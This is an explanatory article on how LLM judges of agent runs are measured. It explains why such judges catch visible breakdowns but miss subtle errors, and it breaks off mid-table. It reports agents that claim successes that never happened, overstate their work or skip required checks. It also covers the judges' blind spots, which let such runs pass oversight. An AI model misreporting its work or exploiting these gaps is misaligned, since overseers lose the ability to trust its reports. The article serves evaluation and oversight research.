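# Why LLM judges catch obvious agent failures and miss subtle errors: precision, recall and how to measure them

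## What a model judge does and how its mistakes are counted

A model judge is a large language model, or a system built on one, that decides whether another system's work is correct. Using one is often called "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers do this when a task has too many acceptable outcomes for a simple program to check and too many runs for people to read. The work often comes from an agent, which is a language model that acts in steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or a database. Many judges of agents flag runs that visibly broke down but accept runs that read like a success and contain a wrong fact, inference or action. This weakness is easy to underestimate because accuracy, agreement with people and precision can all be high even when a judge misses most of the subtle errors.

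The name comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of the method. The study compared GPT-4's choices between pairs of chatbot answers with about 3,000 expert votes. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. But GPT-4's agreement with the experts was only about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality, and it approached 100% only when one was far better. On a small set of maths questions, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials.

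### A refund, and what the judge reads of it

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer support desk where an agent handles refund requests. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure to follow: verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy for the item, confirm that the order is eligible, refund exactly the authorised amount and then reply. An execution failure is a run that visibly breaks down by crashing, looping, returning nothing or stopping early, for example before the agent issues the refund. If the agent instead skips the eligibility check, issues the refund anyway and sends a polite confirmation, it has made a subtle error, and the customer would see nothing wrong.

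The record of the run is called its trajectory. In Mohammadi's notation, it consists of a goal, a sequence of steps and a final reply, where each step holds a thought, a tool call and the tool's result. For web agents, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) defines a trajectory as an alternating sequence of browser states and actions, with the agent's reasoning attached to each action.

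A judge rarely reads all of this. Its view is the part of the trajectory and its surroundings that it reads. Mohammadi compares a view that holds only the request and the reply with one that holds every step. A judge with the narrower view reads the same text whether or not the agent checked eligibility. Views vary a good deal in practice. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares three judges of agents that operate a web browser. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark reads screenshots and the agent's final answer but no list of actions. WebJudge reads the actions and a selection of screenshots but not the final answer. The Universal Verifier, the paper's own system, reads the actions, the final answer and the screenshots most relevant to each of its scoring criteria.

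Verdicts then feed into benchmark scores, training and release decisions. A benchmark score is the share of tasks that an agent completes. In training, verdicts either select the runs a model learns from or serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of judges in both scoring and training agents that operate phones, and reports that a judge that gets 10–15% of runs wrong can change the ranking of agents substantially. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), an environment for training and testing computer-use agents, one judge supplies the headline score and filters the training data. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rates of good and bad behaviour that judges measure go directly into decisions about releasing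 models, and Mohammadi writes that operators often gate agents on a judge's reading of the final reply.

The same mistake matters more in some of these uses than in others. If a training filter rejects a good run, the developer loses one example, but if it accepts a bad run, the model learns from the error. In a benchmark score, the two mistakes partly cancel, which can make a poor judge look well calibrated. At a release gate, a missed error reaches users, while a false alarm takes up some of a reviewer's time. Accuracy alone doesn't reflect these differences because it counts both kinds of mistake equally.

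### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

Testing a judge requires a reference label for every run, which is the verdict the testers treat as true. The label can come from human reviewers, an answer key, a program, or the way the testers constructed the run. Human labels are imperfect. When Lù and colleagues had a second expert label some of their web runs, the two experts agreed on whether a run succeeded 89.3% of the time.

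Once each run has a reference label and a verdict, there are four possible outcomes. Take 1,000 runs, of which 700 are correct, 100 fail obviously and 200 are subtly wrong. The judge flags 95 of the obvious failures, 40 of the subtle errors and 14 of the correct runs. With error as the positive class, meaning that a "positive" verdict is a flag, the counts are these:

| | Run contains an error | Run is correct | Total |
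|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the run | 135 caught errors (true positives) | 14 false alarms (false positives) | 149 |
| Judge accepts the run | 165 missed errors (false negatives) | 686 correct acceptances (true negatives) | 851 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The rates follow by division:

- Prevalence is the share of all runs that contain an error: 300 of 1,000, or 30%.
- Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of runs with an error that the judge flags: 135 of 300, or 45%.
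- Precision is the share of flagged runs that really contain an error: 135 of 149, or about 91%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct runs that the judge flags: 14 of 700, or 2%. Specificity is one minus this rate, 98%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: 135 plus 686 out of 1,000, or about 82%.

A developer who spot-checks this judge's flags will come away satisfied, since nine in ten are genuine. The 165 missed errors sit in the pile that nobody opens. They also inflate the benchmark score. The judge accepts 851 runs and so reports a success rate of 85%, when the true rate is 70%. (With the judge's error rates in hand one can estimate the true figure from the flags, under conditions that matter later.)

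The judge catches 95% of the obvious failures and 20% of the subtle errors, which gives an overall recall of 45% for this mix of errors. If the agent improves and seldom crashes, but still makes 300 errors, 20 of them obvious and 280 subtle, the same judge catches 19 of the obvious failures and 56 of the subtle errors. That is 75 in all, so recall falls to 25%. The reported success rate rises to 91%, although the agent is wrong as often as before.

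A judge's recall therefore depends on the mix of errors it is tested on. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named a wrong entity but only 34% of those that were under-specified, even though the task was only to check short trivia answers against a reference.

### Precision when errors are rare

Precision depends on prevalence as well. The judge draws its caught errors from the wrong runs and its false alarms from the correct ones, so when wrong runs become scarce the false alarms take over. With prevalence q and false-alarm rate f,

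precision = recall·q / (recall·q + f·(1−q)).

The example judge's precision falls as errors become rarer, even if its recall stays at 45% and its false-alarm rate at 2%. Its precision was 91% when errors were common. If 5% of 10,000 runs contain errors, it catches 225 of the 500 errors and raises 190 false alarms among the 9,500 correct runs, so its precision is 54%. If only 1% contain errors, it catches 45 of the 100 errors and raises 198 false alarms, so its precision is below 19% and about four in five of its flags are mistaken.

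Real gates can perform worse. Mohammadi's judge with the narrow view flagged 61% of faulty runs but also 33% of clean ones. The test set contained three faulty runs for every clean one, which inflates precision. Mohammadi calculates that the judge's precision would be 0.09 if only 5% of runs were faulty. A small test also leaves precision uncertain. A second judge, which read every step, flagged none of 100 clean runs, so its observed precision was perfect. But that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%, and by the same calculation, its precision would then be 0.55 at a 5% fault rate.

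### When success is the positive class

Everything so far treats an error as the positive. Many papers on agents instead call a successful run the positive. Wang and colleagues state this explicitly, and Lù and colleagues, Rosset and colleagues and *CUA-Universe* follow the same convention. It is natural when the goal is to collect good runs for training, but it means that a "false positive" in these papers is a missed error.

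| Term when success is positive | What it measures | Example judge |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | a wrong run that the judge accepts | 165 runs |
| False negative | a correct run that the judge flags | 14 runs |
| Precision | share of accepted runs that are correct | 81% |
| Recall | share of correct runs that the judge accepts (specificity) | 98% |
| False-positive rate | share of wrong runs accepted (one minus error recall) | 55% |
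| False-negative rate | the false-alarm rate | 2% |

So the judge that misses more than half of all errors can still have a precision of 81% and a recall of 98% when success is the positive class. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.88 with success as the positive class and 0.60 with error as the positive class. Collot and colleagues trace the difficulty to an asymmetry between precision and recall. Swapping the classes turns recall into the recall of the other class, but it turns precision into a different quantity.

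Error recall is one minus the false-positive rate, because both are fractions of the wrong runs. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that call tools and work with images, the strictest judge passed 2 of the 56 runs that a majority of human annotators had marked as failed, so its error recall is 54 out of 56, or 96%.

Precision and recall take one more ingredient, the true success rate. Call it s, and let P and R be the precision and recall for success. The judge accepts a share R of the correct runs, so accepted correct runs make up R·s of all runs. These are a fraction P of everything it accepts, so it accepts R·s/P in total. Subtract the correct ones and R·s·(1−P)/P remains, the accepted runs that are wrong. Divide by the share of runs that are wrong, 1−s, and the result is

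share of wrong runs accepted = R·s·(1−P) / (P·(1−s)).

Error recall is one minus the share of failures that the judge passes. For the example judge, R is 0.98, s is 0.70 and P is 0.806, so that share is 0.55, the same 165 out of 300 as before. The false-alarm rate is 1−R.

Precision and recall don't show what share of failed runs a judge accepts unless the success rate is also known. Lù and colleagues report that no model judge in their test exceeded 70% precision, and they describe this as 30% of trajectories wrongly marked successful. It is 30% of the *accepted* trajectories. Their most precise judge had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, and according to their experts the agents succeeded in about 27% of the test runs. By the formula, this judge accepted about 13% of the failed runs. If half of the runs had succeeded, the same precision and recall would have meant that it accepted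 36% of the failed runs.

The way testers draw their sample can cause a similar confusion. *CUA-Universe* validated its judge on 480 runs that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. Humans found 5 imperfect runs in the first set and 25 fully successful ones in the second, and the paper calls the resulting 5.2% a false-negative rate. But a false-negative rate is a share of successful runs, and this is a share of rejected runs. It shows that the precision of the judge's rejections is about 95%. Calculating recall also requires the share of all runs that the judge accepts, because if it accepts far more runs than it rejects, even a small error rate among the accepted runs can mean more missed failures than caught ones. The paper does use those acceptance rates to reweight its overall agreement figure.

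### Why accuracy and agreement can mislead

Accuracy gives every run the same weight, so the larger class dominates it. A judge that accepted all 1,000 runs in the example would have an accuracy of 70%, or 95% at a prevalence of 5%. Collot and colleagues give a less extreme case from their own evaluations, with 1,000 samples of which 20% were positive. One judge caught 40 of the 200 positives and raised no false alarms, so its precision was 100% and its accuracy 84%, even though it missed four out of five positives. Its accuracy was also higher than that of another judge that caught 50.

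Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It asks how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater kept its own rate of flagging but flagged runs independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the example, observed agreement is 0.821. The judge flags 14.9% of runs and the reference labels mark 30% as wrong, so chance agreement is 0.149 × 0.30 + 0.851 × 0.70, or 0.640. Kappa is then (0.821 − 0.640) / (1 − 0.640), about 0.50. The judge that accepts every run has a kappa of 0, regardless of its accuracy.

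Two recent validations show how much correcting for chance agreement can matter. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write programs that find bugs in code, compared its judge with human majorities on 600 decisions. The judge and the human majorities each labelled slightly more than half of the items positive, so chance agreement was 0.506. Observed agreement was 0.927, which gave a kappa of 0.852. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, compared a judge with a programmatic measure of whether answers were grounded in the tool record. The two agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces, but kappa was only 0.09. The judge classified 6.4% of answers as grounded and the program classified 20.9% as grounded, so random verdicts at those rates would agree about 75% of the time.

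Kappa still does not measure recall, because swapping the judge and the reference leaves it unchanged. Suppose a second judge flags 300 runs in a set with 149 errors and catches 135 of them. Its kappa is also 0.50, but its recall is 91% and its precision 45%, the reverse of the first judge's figures. Kappa also changes with the mix of errors. The first judge's kappa drops from 0.50 to 0.29 when the 300 errors in its set become 20 obvious and 280 subtle ones.

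Thakur and colleagues prefer Scott's pi to kappa. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own flagging rate, so it partly adjusts away the difference between the two rates that arises when a judge flags too little. Scott's pi uses the average of the two rates instead. For the example judge, pi is 0.49, so the choice hardly matters here. Their warning about raw agreement matters more, because judges that agreed with humans on more than 90% of answers could still give a model a score more than 10 points away from the human one.

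Collot and colleagues recommend dropping chance correction and reporting balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and specificity. For the example judge that is 71.5%, well below the earlier figure of 82%. Balanced accuracy does not depend on prevalence, which makes it a better single number for choosing between judges. But it can still change when the mix of errors changes, because it includes recall.

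Agreement with humans is also a weak measure of a judge if people find the errors hard to spot. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents on reasoning tasks, a model and two human annotators marked which kinds of error each trajectory contained. The model agreed with the humans on 88.0% of decisions, slightly more than the humans agreed with each other. But kappa was 0.54, and the F1 score for the errors themselves was 0.61, compared with 0.55 between the two humans. Most of the 88% came from decisions where everyone agreed that an error was absent.

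Repeatability is even less informative about missed errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines it as the extent to which a fixed judge returns the same verdict on identical input, and treats it as separate from bias. Repeatability is worth measuring because an unstable judge makes single-run scores unstable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which studies agents that overstate their work, sent 774 runs to the same judge eight times each. All eight verdicts matched in 91% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. This consistency rules out sampling noise as the source of the paper's findings, but it doesn't show that the majority verdicts were correct.

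Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers. Two of the judges had test-retest reliability of at least 0.95 but markedly favoured answers because of their position. They point out that a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), judges scored 0.945 for keeping a verdict steady when it should stay the same, but 0.319 for responding when the quality being judged changed. If the example judge accepts the same 160 subtle errors every time it reads them, its repeatability is perfect, but repeated votes cannot raise its recall on subtle errors above 20%.

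## What judges catch and what they accept on human-labelled runs

When tested against human labels, the judges of 2024 behave much like the example judge. Most of their flags are right, but they miss most errors. Later results vary more. On agent runs labelled in 2025 and 2026, error recall ranges from 60% to 98%, depending on the judge's model, its instructions and how visibly the agents failed. Several of the newest judges instead reject a good deal of sound work.

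### Errors in single responses

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReaLMistake, a test set of 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The three tasks were to write and solve a maths word problem that meets a list of requirements, to check every piece of information in a claim against supplied evidence, and to answer a factual question or call it unanswerable if it contains a factual mistake. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students spent about 90 hours labelling the responses, with a second annotator verifying each label. Twelve models then judged the responses. The results below are averages over four prompts and cover only the responses GPT-4 wrote.

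| Task | Claude 3 Opus: recall / precision | GPT-4 (January 2024): recall / precision | Human expert: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 36% / 95% | 60% / 89% | 82% / 100% |
| Fact verification | 39% / 78% | 12% / 95% | 96% / 96% |
| Answerability | 26% / 75% | 13% / 88% | 86% / 95% |

About 62% of these responses contained an error, so flagging at random would have had a precision of about 62%. Claude 3 Opus's 75% precision on the answerability task is a modest improvement on that. GPT-4 is a clearer example of a judge that rarely flags errors but is nearly always right when it does. On fact verification, it flagged only about 1% of the correct responses but missed 88% of the errors. The older June 2023 version of GPT-4 had perfect precision and 7% recall on the same task.

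The same judge, the January 2024 GPT-4, caught a much larger share of a weaker model's errors. It caught 87%, 55% and 62% of the errors in Llama 2's responses to the three tasks, compared with 60%, 12% and 13% in GPT-4's own. This suggests that recall depends on which model made the errors, and that a judge tested on a weak model's work may catch a smaller share of a strong model's errors.

Weaker judges flagged too many correct responses. Llama 2 70B caught 83% of GPT-4's fact-verification errors, but its precision was 62%, no better than random flagging. Across the twelve judges, Kamoi and colleagues found that models rated higher as chatbots had higher precision and lower recall on GPT-4's responses. Asking a judge to "detect errors" instead of asking whether the response was valid raised recall by 17 points on average, but such changes in wording had little effect on the strongest models.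 Sampling five verdicts, letting several models vote and supplying written evaluation steps didn't improve detection.

In a trivia study from the same year, Thakur and colleagues measured recall for each type of error. They labelled 900 answers from a small Llama 2 model by hand and counted how often two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, rejected the wrong ones. Their sample question asks for the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey.

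| Type of error | GPT-4 Turbo: recall | Llama 3 70B: recall |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong person or thing | 98% | 97% |
| Lists too many names | 90% | 90% |
| Lists too few names | 80% | 60% |
| Under-specified, such as "Edward" for Edward VI | 34% | 23% |
| Other, such as "I do not know" | 20% | 40% |

Wrong names and under-specified answers were common. Every other type made up less than 3% of the sample, so its row is based on at most two dozen answers.

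The judges mostly didn't apply the standard by which the human graders rejected "Edward", though their instructions came from the same guidelines. That standard may seem pedantic, but people could apply it consistently. The graders agreed almost perfectly, with an average Scott's pi of 0.96 against their majority vote.

Thakur and colleagues also estimate how lenient each judge is. They treat a judge as giving the right verdict with probability P_c and, in the remaining cases, accepting the answer with probability P_+. Its error recall is then

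P_c + (1 − P_c)(1 − P_+),

and its false-alarm rate is the second term alone. GPT-4 Turbo, with values of 0.87 and 0.69, has an implied recall of 91% and a false-alarm rate of 4%. Llama 2 70B, with 0.66 and 0.99, has a recall of 66% and almost no false alarms, because when it goes wrong it nearly always accepts. GPT-4 Turbo's overall recall is so high because wrong names were by far the commonest error.

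### Web agents in 2025

Agents leave longer records than chatbots and fail in more ways. The AgentRewardBench benchmark (Lù et al.) contains 1,302 web runs by agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL. An expert labelled each run for success, side effects and repetition. Twelve LLM judges from early 2025 then evaluated the 1,106 runs in the test split.

None of the twelve judges exceeded 70% precision for success, but they caught most of the failures. The experts marked 295 of the test runs as successes and 811 as failures. Those counts imply that the judges flagged between 73% and 88% of the failures and between 10% and 29% of the successes. The most precise judge was GPT-4o reading the agent's steps and a text outline of the final page. It flagged about 87% of the failures and 17% of the successes, and 93% of its flags were correct.

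However, many of these runs failed obviously. The published recall figures for repetition are consistent with 584 runs in which the agent looped, more than half of the test portion. Even if every successful run looped, at least 289 of the 811 failed runs must also have looped. The five benchmarks also differ a good deal. The counts in this table follow from the percentages that Lù and colleagues report for each benchmark.

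| Benchmark | Runs | Successes | Runs with a loop | Failures GPT-4o flagged | Successes GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (shops, forums, maps) | 310 | 119 | 37% | 76% | 11% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks with images) | 276 | 79 | 46% | 80% | 14% |
| WorkArena (basic office tasks) | 64 | 37 | 34% | 93% | 5% |
| WorkArena++ (multi-step office tasks) | 348 | 52 | 78% | 94% | 44% |
| AssistantBench (open web research) | 108 | 8 | 46% | 98% | 13% |

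The judge accepted almost a quarter of the failed runs on WebArena but only 6% on WorkArena++, where most runs looped. Loops don't explain the whole difference, because the judge was also much stricter on WorkArena++, rejecting 44% of the successful runs, and it did well on WorkArena, where few runs looped. WorkArena++ supplies more than a third of all the failures, so it pulls the judge's overall recall of 87% well above its recall on WebArena.

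The labels for repetition and side effects show that a judge's performance depends on the kind of fault. GPT-4o found 97% of the looping runs, and 80% of the runs it flagged for looping did loop. It also found 66 of the 72 runs with side effects (92%), but it flagged about 860 of the 1,106 runs to do so, which gave it a precision of 7.7%. Flagging runs at random would have given a precision of 6.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the final screenshot, flagged far fewer runs and found 44% of the side effects, with a precision of 14%.

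A loop is easy to recognise because the same action recurs in the record. To spot a side effect, the judge has to work out which actions the user didn't ask for and whether they changed anything. The judge had to say whether unnecessary actions "could lead to" side effects, which is true of almost any clumsy run, so the wording may have made the problem worse.

Lù and colleagues read through the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and describe four common ones. They don't count them, but the examples are all accepted failures:

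- The agent misreads the screen and the judge takes its word. Asked for the item in the second row and second column, one agent opened an item in the first row and wrote that it was the right one. A judge without the screenshots agreed.
- The agent claims a success that never happened. After several failed attempts to apply a search filter, an agent stated that the filter was on, and the judge repeated the claim in its own reasoning.
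- The judge overlooks part of the instruction. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent found the cereal and stopped before paying, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.
- The judge misunderstands an action. An agent found a travel time and then reported the task as infeasible instead of answering. The judge noticed that the time was on the screen and passed the run.

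In the first two cases, the judge relied on the agent's account of its own work. In the other two, the judge could have caught the failure by comparing the last action in the record with the request.

### Phone agents in 2026

In a paper published in August 2026, Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on 931 runs by agents that operate Android phones, of which 492 succeeded and 439 failed. They paired each of six judge methods, five from existing benchmarks and their own simple baseline, with each of five models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.6V and Qwen2.5-VL-72B). Error recall equals twice their reported balanced accuracy, minus the recall for success.

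On this conversion, the thirty judges caught between 60% and 94% of the failures. Qwen with the method from SPA-Bench, a phone benchmark, caught the fewest failures and flagged only 2% of the successes, which fits the familiar pattern. GPT-5-mini with the same method did better on balance, catching 85% of the failures and flagging just under 5% of the successes. GPT-5-mini with a method that breaks the task into "essential states" and requires all of them caught the most failures, but it also flagged 36% of the successes. Gemini 3 Flash with the simple baseline had the highest accuracy, catching 85% of the failures and flagging 4% of the successes.

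Wang and colleagues looked for cases that no choice of method fixes by collecting the runs that at least four of the five existing methods got wrong. They did this once with GPT-5-mini as the model and once with Qwen, and sorted the cases into seven categories. Two raters independently classified a sample of 30 cases and agreed on 29.

| Category | Kind of mistake | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
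| Constraint violation: the agent ignores a condition such as "nearest" | missed error | 5 | 27 |
| Partial completion: the agent does only some of the task | missed error | 5 | 27 |
| Surface match: the screen merely looks right | missed error | 8 | 17 |
| Last-frame anchoring: the judge overlooks success at an earlier step | false alarm | 12 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar success state: the judge demands more than the task does | false alarm | 9 | 4 |
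| Invisible state change: no screenshot shows the result | false alarm | 7 | 1 |
| Verification gap: nothing confirms an action such as a deletion | false alarm | 2 | 1 |
| Total | | 48 | 78 |

With Qwen, 71 of the 78 cases are missed errors, about one in six of all the failed runs. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of the 48 are false alarms. Both models judged the same runs with the same methods, so whether a judge tends to miss errors or raise false alarms depends largely on the model. Both models failed on only 22 cases, 17 of which were missed errors.

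The errors that judges miss are subtle. In one run, the agent was asked to find the nearest parking lot and opened one from a list of search results, but no judge checked whether it was the closest. In another, the agent typed the right text into a note with the right name but never saved the file. A third agent reached a page of flights from Hong Kong to London on the right date but never said which was cheapest, and every judge passed it. In all three runs, the screen showed most of what a success would show. False alarms tend to come from missing evidence. One agent created the folder it was asked for and then moved to another screen, and judges that focused on the last screenshot failed the run.

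Wang and colleagues also used judges' verdicts as the reward in training. On the 205 runs from AndroidWorld, one of the six source benchmarks, GPT-5.2 and Qwen were both 88.8% accurate, but GPT-5.2 accepted 4 of the 127 failures and rejected 19 of the 78 successes, while Qwen accepted 18 failures and rejected 5 successes. The agent trained on GPT-5.2's verdicts reached a success rate of 42.6% on the easier tasks, compared with 39.9% for the one trained on Qwen's. This only weakly supports the view that accepted failures do more harm in training than rejected successes, because these are the best results from each training run, and at the final step the two agents tied on the full set of tasks.

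### Frontier judges in late 2026

In November 2026, *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested current models as judges on 292 of the AgentRewardBench runs, 92 of which the experts had marked as successes. Each judge read the goal, the agent's steps with its reasoning cut to 400 characters, and part of the text of the final page. It then gave a probability that the run had succeeded, with 0.5 as the threshold for accepting it. The last row of the table shows the results for a small "decision model" that returns probabilities without writing any text.

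| Judge | Failures flagged, of 200 | Successes flagged, of 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 196 (98%) | 60 (65%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 194 (97%) | 42 (46%) |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 186 (93%) | 32 (35%) |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 183 (92%) | 34 (37%) |
| Kev-4B | 157 (79%) | 11 (12%) |

These judges miss very few failures but raise more false alarms. The change comes partly from strictness and partly from skill. The area under the ROC curve measures skill separately from strictness. It is the chance that a judge scores a random successful run higher than a random failed one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Opus 5.5 scored 0.933, Kev-4B 0.887 and Haiku 5.5 only 0.874. Haiku therefore has the highest recall in the table but is the worst at telling good runs from bad. Missing screenshots probably don't fully explain the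 strictness, because the 2025 GPT-4o judge also read only text and flagged 17% of the successes in the full test set.

The same Claude and GPT judges detect loops much better than side effects. Subramanian reports F1 scores of 84–90% for loops and 27–34% for side effects, so the contrast found in 2025 persists.

A recall of 97% on these runs is also weak evidence of how well a judge would do on current agents. The runs come from models of late 2024 and early 2025, which often failed by repeating the same steps, and newer agents fail less visibly. For *iOSWorld*, a benchmark of iPhone tasks published in June 2026, four annotators graded 128 runs by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, marking every criterion in each task's rubric. The benchmark's model judge disagreed with them on 148 criteria. It was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69, so it had no strong bias in either direction on this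 newer agent's runs.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (June 2026) compares obvious and subtle failures more directly. It separates honest failures, in which the agent says that it did not finish, from false successes, in which it claims to have finished but has not. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B all gave higher failure scores to runs that ended in an admission than to runs that ended in a confident claim, by 0.27 to 0.36, regardless of what had actually happened. On tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, the judges' highest area under the ROC curve was 0.65. Giving Sonnet 4.5 the full task specification barely changed its score, from 0.640 to 0.632. These judges were responding to the agent's description of its work, which differs between obvious and subtle failures.

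### How far to trust the labels

All of these rates are calculated as if the human verdict were correct, but people disagree more about agent runs than about short answers. On trivia, individual graders matched the majority 98.5% of the time. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 88.4% of phone runs and 89.3% of web runs. In both agent studies, the annotators discussed disagreements before settling on a label.

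Disagreement at this level distorts a judge's false-alarm rate far more than its recall when most runs fail. If two experts make mistakes independently and at the same rate, and they disagree on 10.7% of runs, each mislabels about 5.7%. In the web test set, where 27% of runs are labelled successes, a perfect judge would appear to miss 2% of the failures and flag 16% of the successes. The second figure is larger because failures are common, so even the few that an expert wrongly passes make up a large share of the runs labelled successes. GPT-4o's false-alarm rate of 17% in 2025 is therefore close to what label noise alone could produce. Opus 5.5's rate of 46% is well above the 13% or so that the same calculation gives for its 292 runs.

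People also miss subtle errors. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (October 2026) gave an annotator with a background in software engineering 30 failed runs and 10 successful ones. The annotator did not know the outcomes and had to mark the step where the agent went wrong, if there was one. The annotator found no mistake in 7 of the failed runs and flagged one of the successful ones, which gives a recall of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 10% on a very small sample. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the same runs and chose the same step as the annotator in half of the failed ones.

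If someone who only read the record had supplied the reference labels, those seven failures would have counted as successes. A judge that accepted them would have been marked correct on all seven, while a better judge that flagged them would have been marked down for seven false alarms. Such labels can therefore make a judge's recall on subtle errors look higher than it is. Reviewers have also revised their labels after reading a judge's reasons, so a human label isn't always final.

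Programs that check the outcome avoid this problem but can reject successful runs. Lù and colleagues found that the benchmarks' official checking programs passed only 55.9% of the runs their experts judged successful. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent that replied in a full sentence, naming Acadia National Park, failed because the program accepted only the park's name. On WebArena, the programs also ranked the Qwen agent above the GPT-4o agent, while the experts put GPT-4o ahead by nine points.

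A judge tested against these programs would look worse than it is. The programs rejected 909 of the 1,106 web runs, but the experts judged 130 of those successful. A judge that agreed with the experts on every run would therefore appear to miss 130 errors, giving it an error recall of 86%, and to raise false alarms on 16% of the runs the programs passed.

How well a checking program agrees with human labels depends largely on what it checks. AndroidWorld's checkers inspect the state of the phone instead of comparing strings of text. They accepted 1 of the 127 runs that Wang and colleagues' human labels marked as failures, and rejected 10 of the 78 marked as successes. If these checkers supplied the reference, a judge that agreed fully with the human labels would have a measured error recall of 93%.

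## Errors that never reach the judge, and tests with planted errors

The simplest reason a judge misses an error is that its input contains no evidence of it. A refund agent that skips the eligibility check but pays the right amount can send exactly the same reply as one that ran the check. A judge that reads only the request and the reply can't distinguish the two runs, so even if its verdicts vary between readings, it will flag both equally often on average. A larger model or a better prompt can't change this, but a judge that can also inspect the order system might find evidence of the skipped check.

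This explains part of the gap between obvious and subtle errors. When a run breaks down, there is usually some sign of it in the reply, such as an empty answer or a promise to get back to the customer, but there is no sign of a skipped check.

Agents do make such errors on their own. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs by three agents on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark that scores only the outcome of a run. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes contained a violation. A GPT-5 judge labeled the violations, some of which were misstatements that a reader of the conversation could have noticed. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on the successor benchmark, tau2-bench, broke at least one procedural rule, but many of the breaches were trivial, such as sending a message and a tool call at the same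 time. *MANTRA* (2026), which tests how well six models follow written procedures, is closer to the refund case, since 76% of the failed checks were due to missing tool calls.

### Planting errors at a support desk

To measure what a judge can detect, Mohammadi built pairs of runs that differ by a single known error. A simulated support desk generates refund requests in six scenarios. Two call for a refund, either in full or minus a restocking fee. In the other four, the agent should escalate the case because the refund window has expired, the item is non-refundable, the order belongs to someone else, or the shop has already refunded it. A fixed script handles every request correctly, which an automated test confirms for each generated case.

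A program then makes one edit to the script's list of actions and runs the edited list in a fresh copy of the environment, so the tool results are real responses to the edited calls. The environment's refund tool is designed to pay out on orders that nobody has checked, as a real payment system would, because otherwise an agent could never skip the check and still complete the refund.

The program plants six types of error, 50 of each. With 100 correct runs, that makes 400 trajectories. The correct run from which a faulty one was made is its "clean parent". Five judges examined all 400 trajectories:

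- a program that applies eight hand-written rules to the steps;
- Qwen2.5 14B, a small open-weight model, reading only the request and the reply;
- the same model reading every step, with an instruction to check each one against the procedure;
- Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, with the same view and instruction;
- a majority vote over three samples from the step-checking Qwen judge.

### Paired discrimination

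Four of the six error types leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge had no evidence of them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these errors, depending on the type. Those flags can't have been detections, although counting them as detections would give moderate recall.

Paired discrimination exposes the problem. It is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean parents that it flags. For n pairs, let b₁₀ be the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run and b₀₁ the number in which it flags only the parent. Then

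Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n.

A judge that flags every error and no correct run scores 1. One that flags everything, flags nothing or flags at random scores 0.

When the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy, the reply-only judge flagged 17 of the 50 faulty runs. It also flagged the clean parents of those 17 runs and no other parents, so Δ is 0 and its 34% recall is the same as its false-alarm rate on these cases. When the agent stopped early, the judge flagged all 50 faulty runs and 17 of the parents, so Δ is 33/50, or 0.66. When the agent added an invented promise to the reply, the judge flagged only the faulty run in 10 pairs and only the parent in 2, so Δ is 8/50, or 0.16.

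| Planted error | Reply | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: Δ | Step-checking judge: Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | unchanged | 34% | 0.00 | +1.00 |
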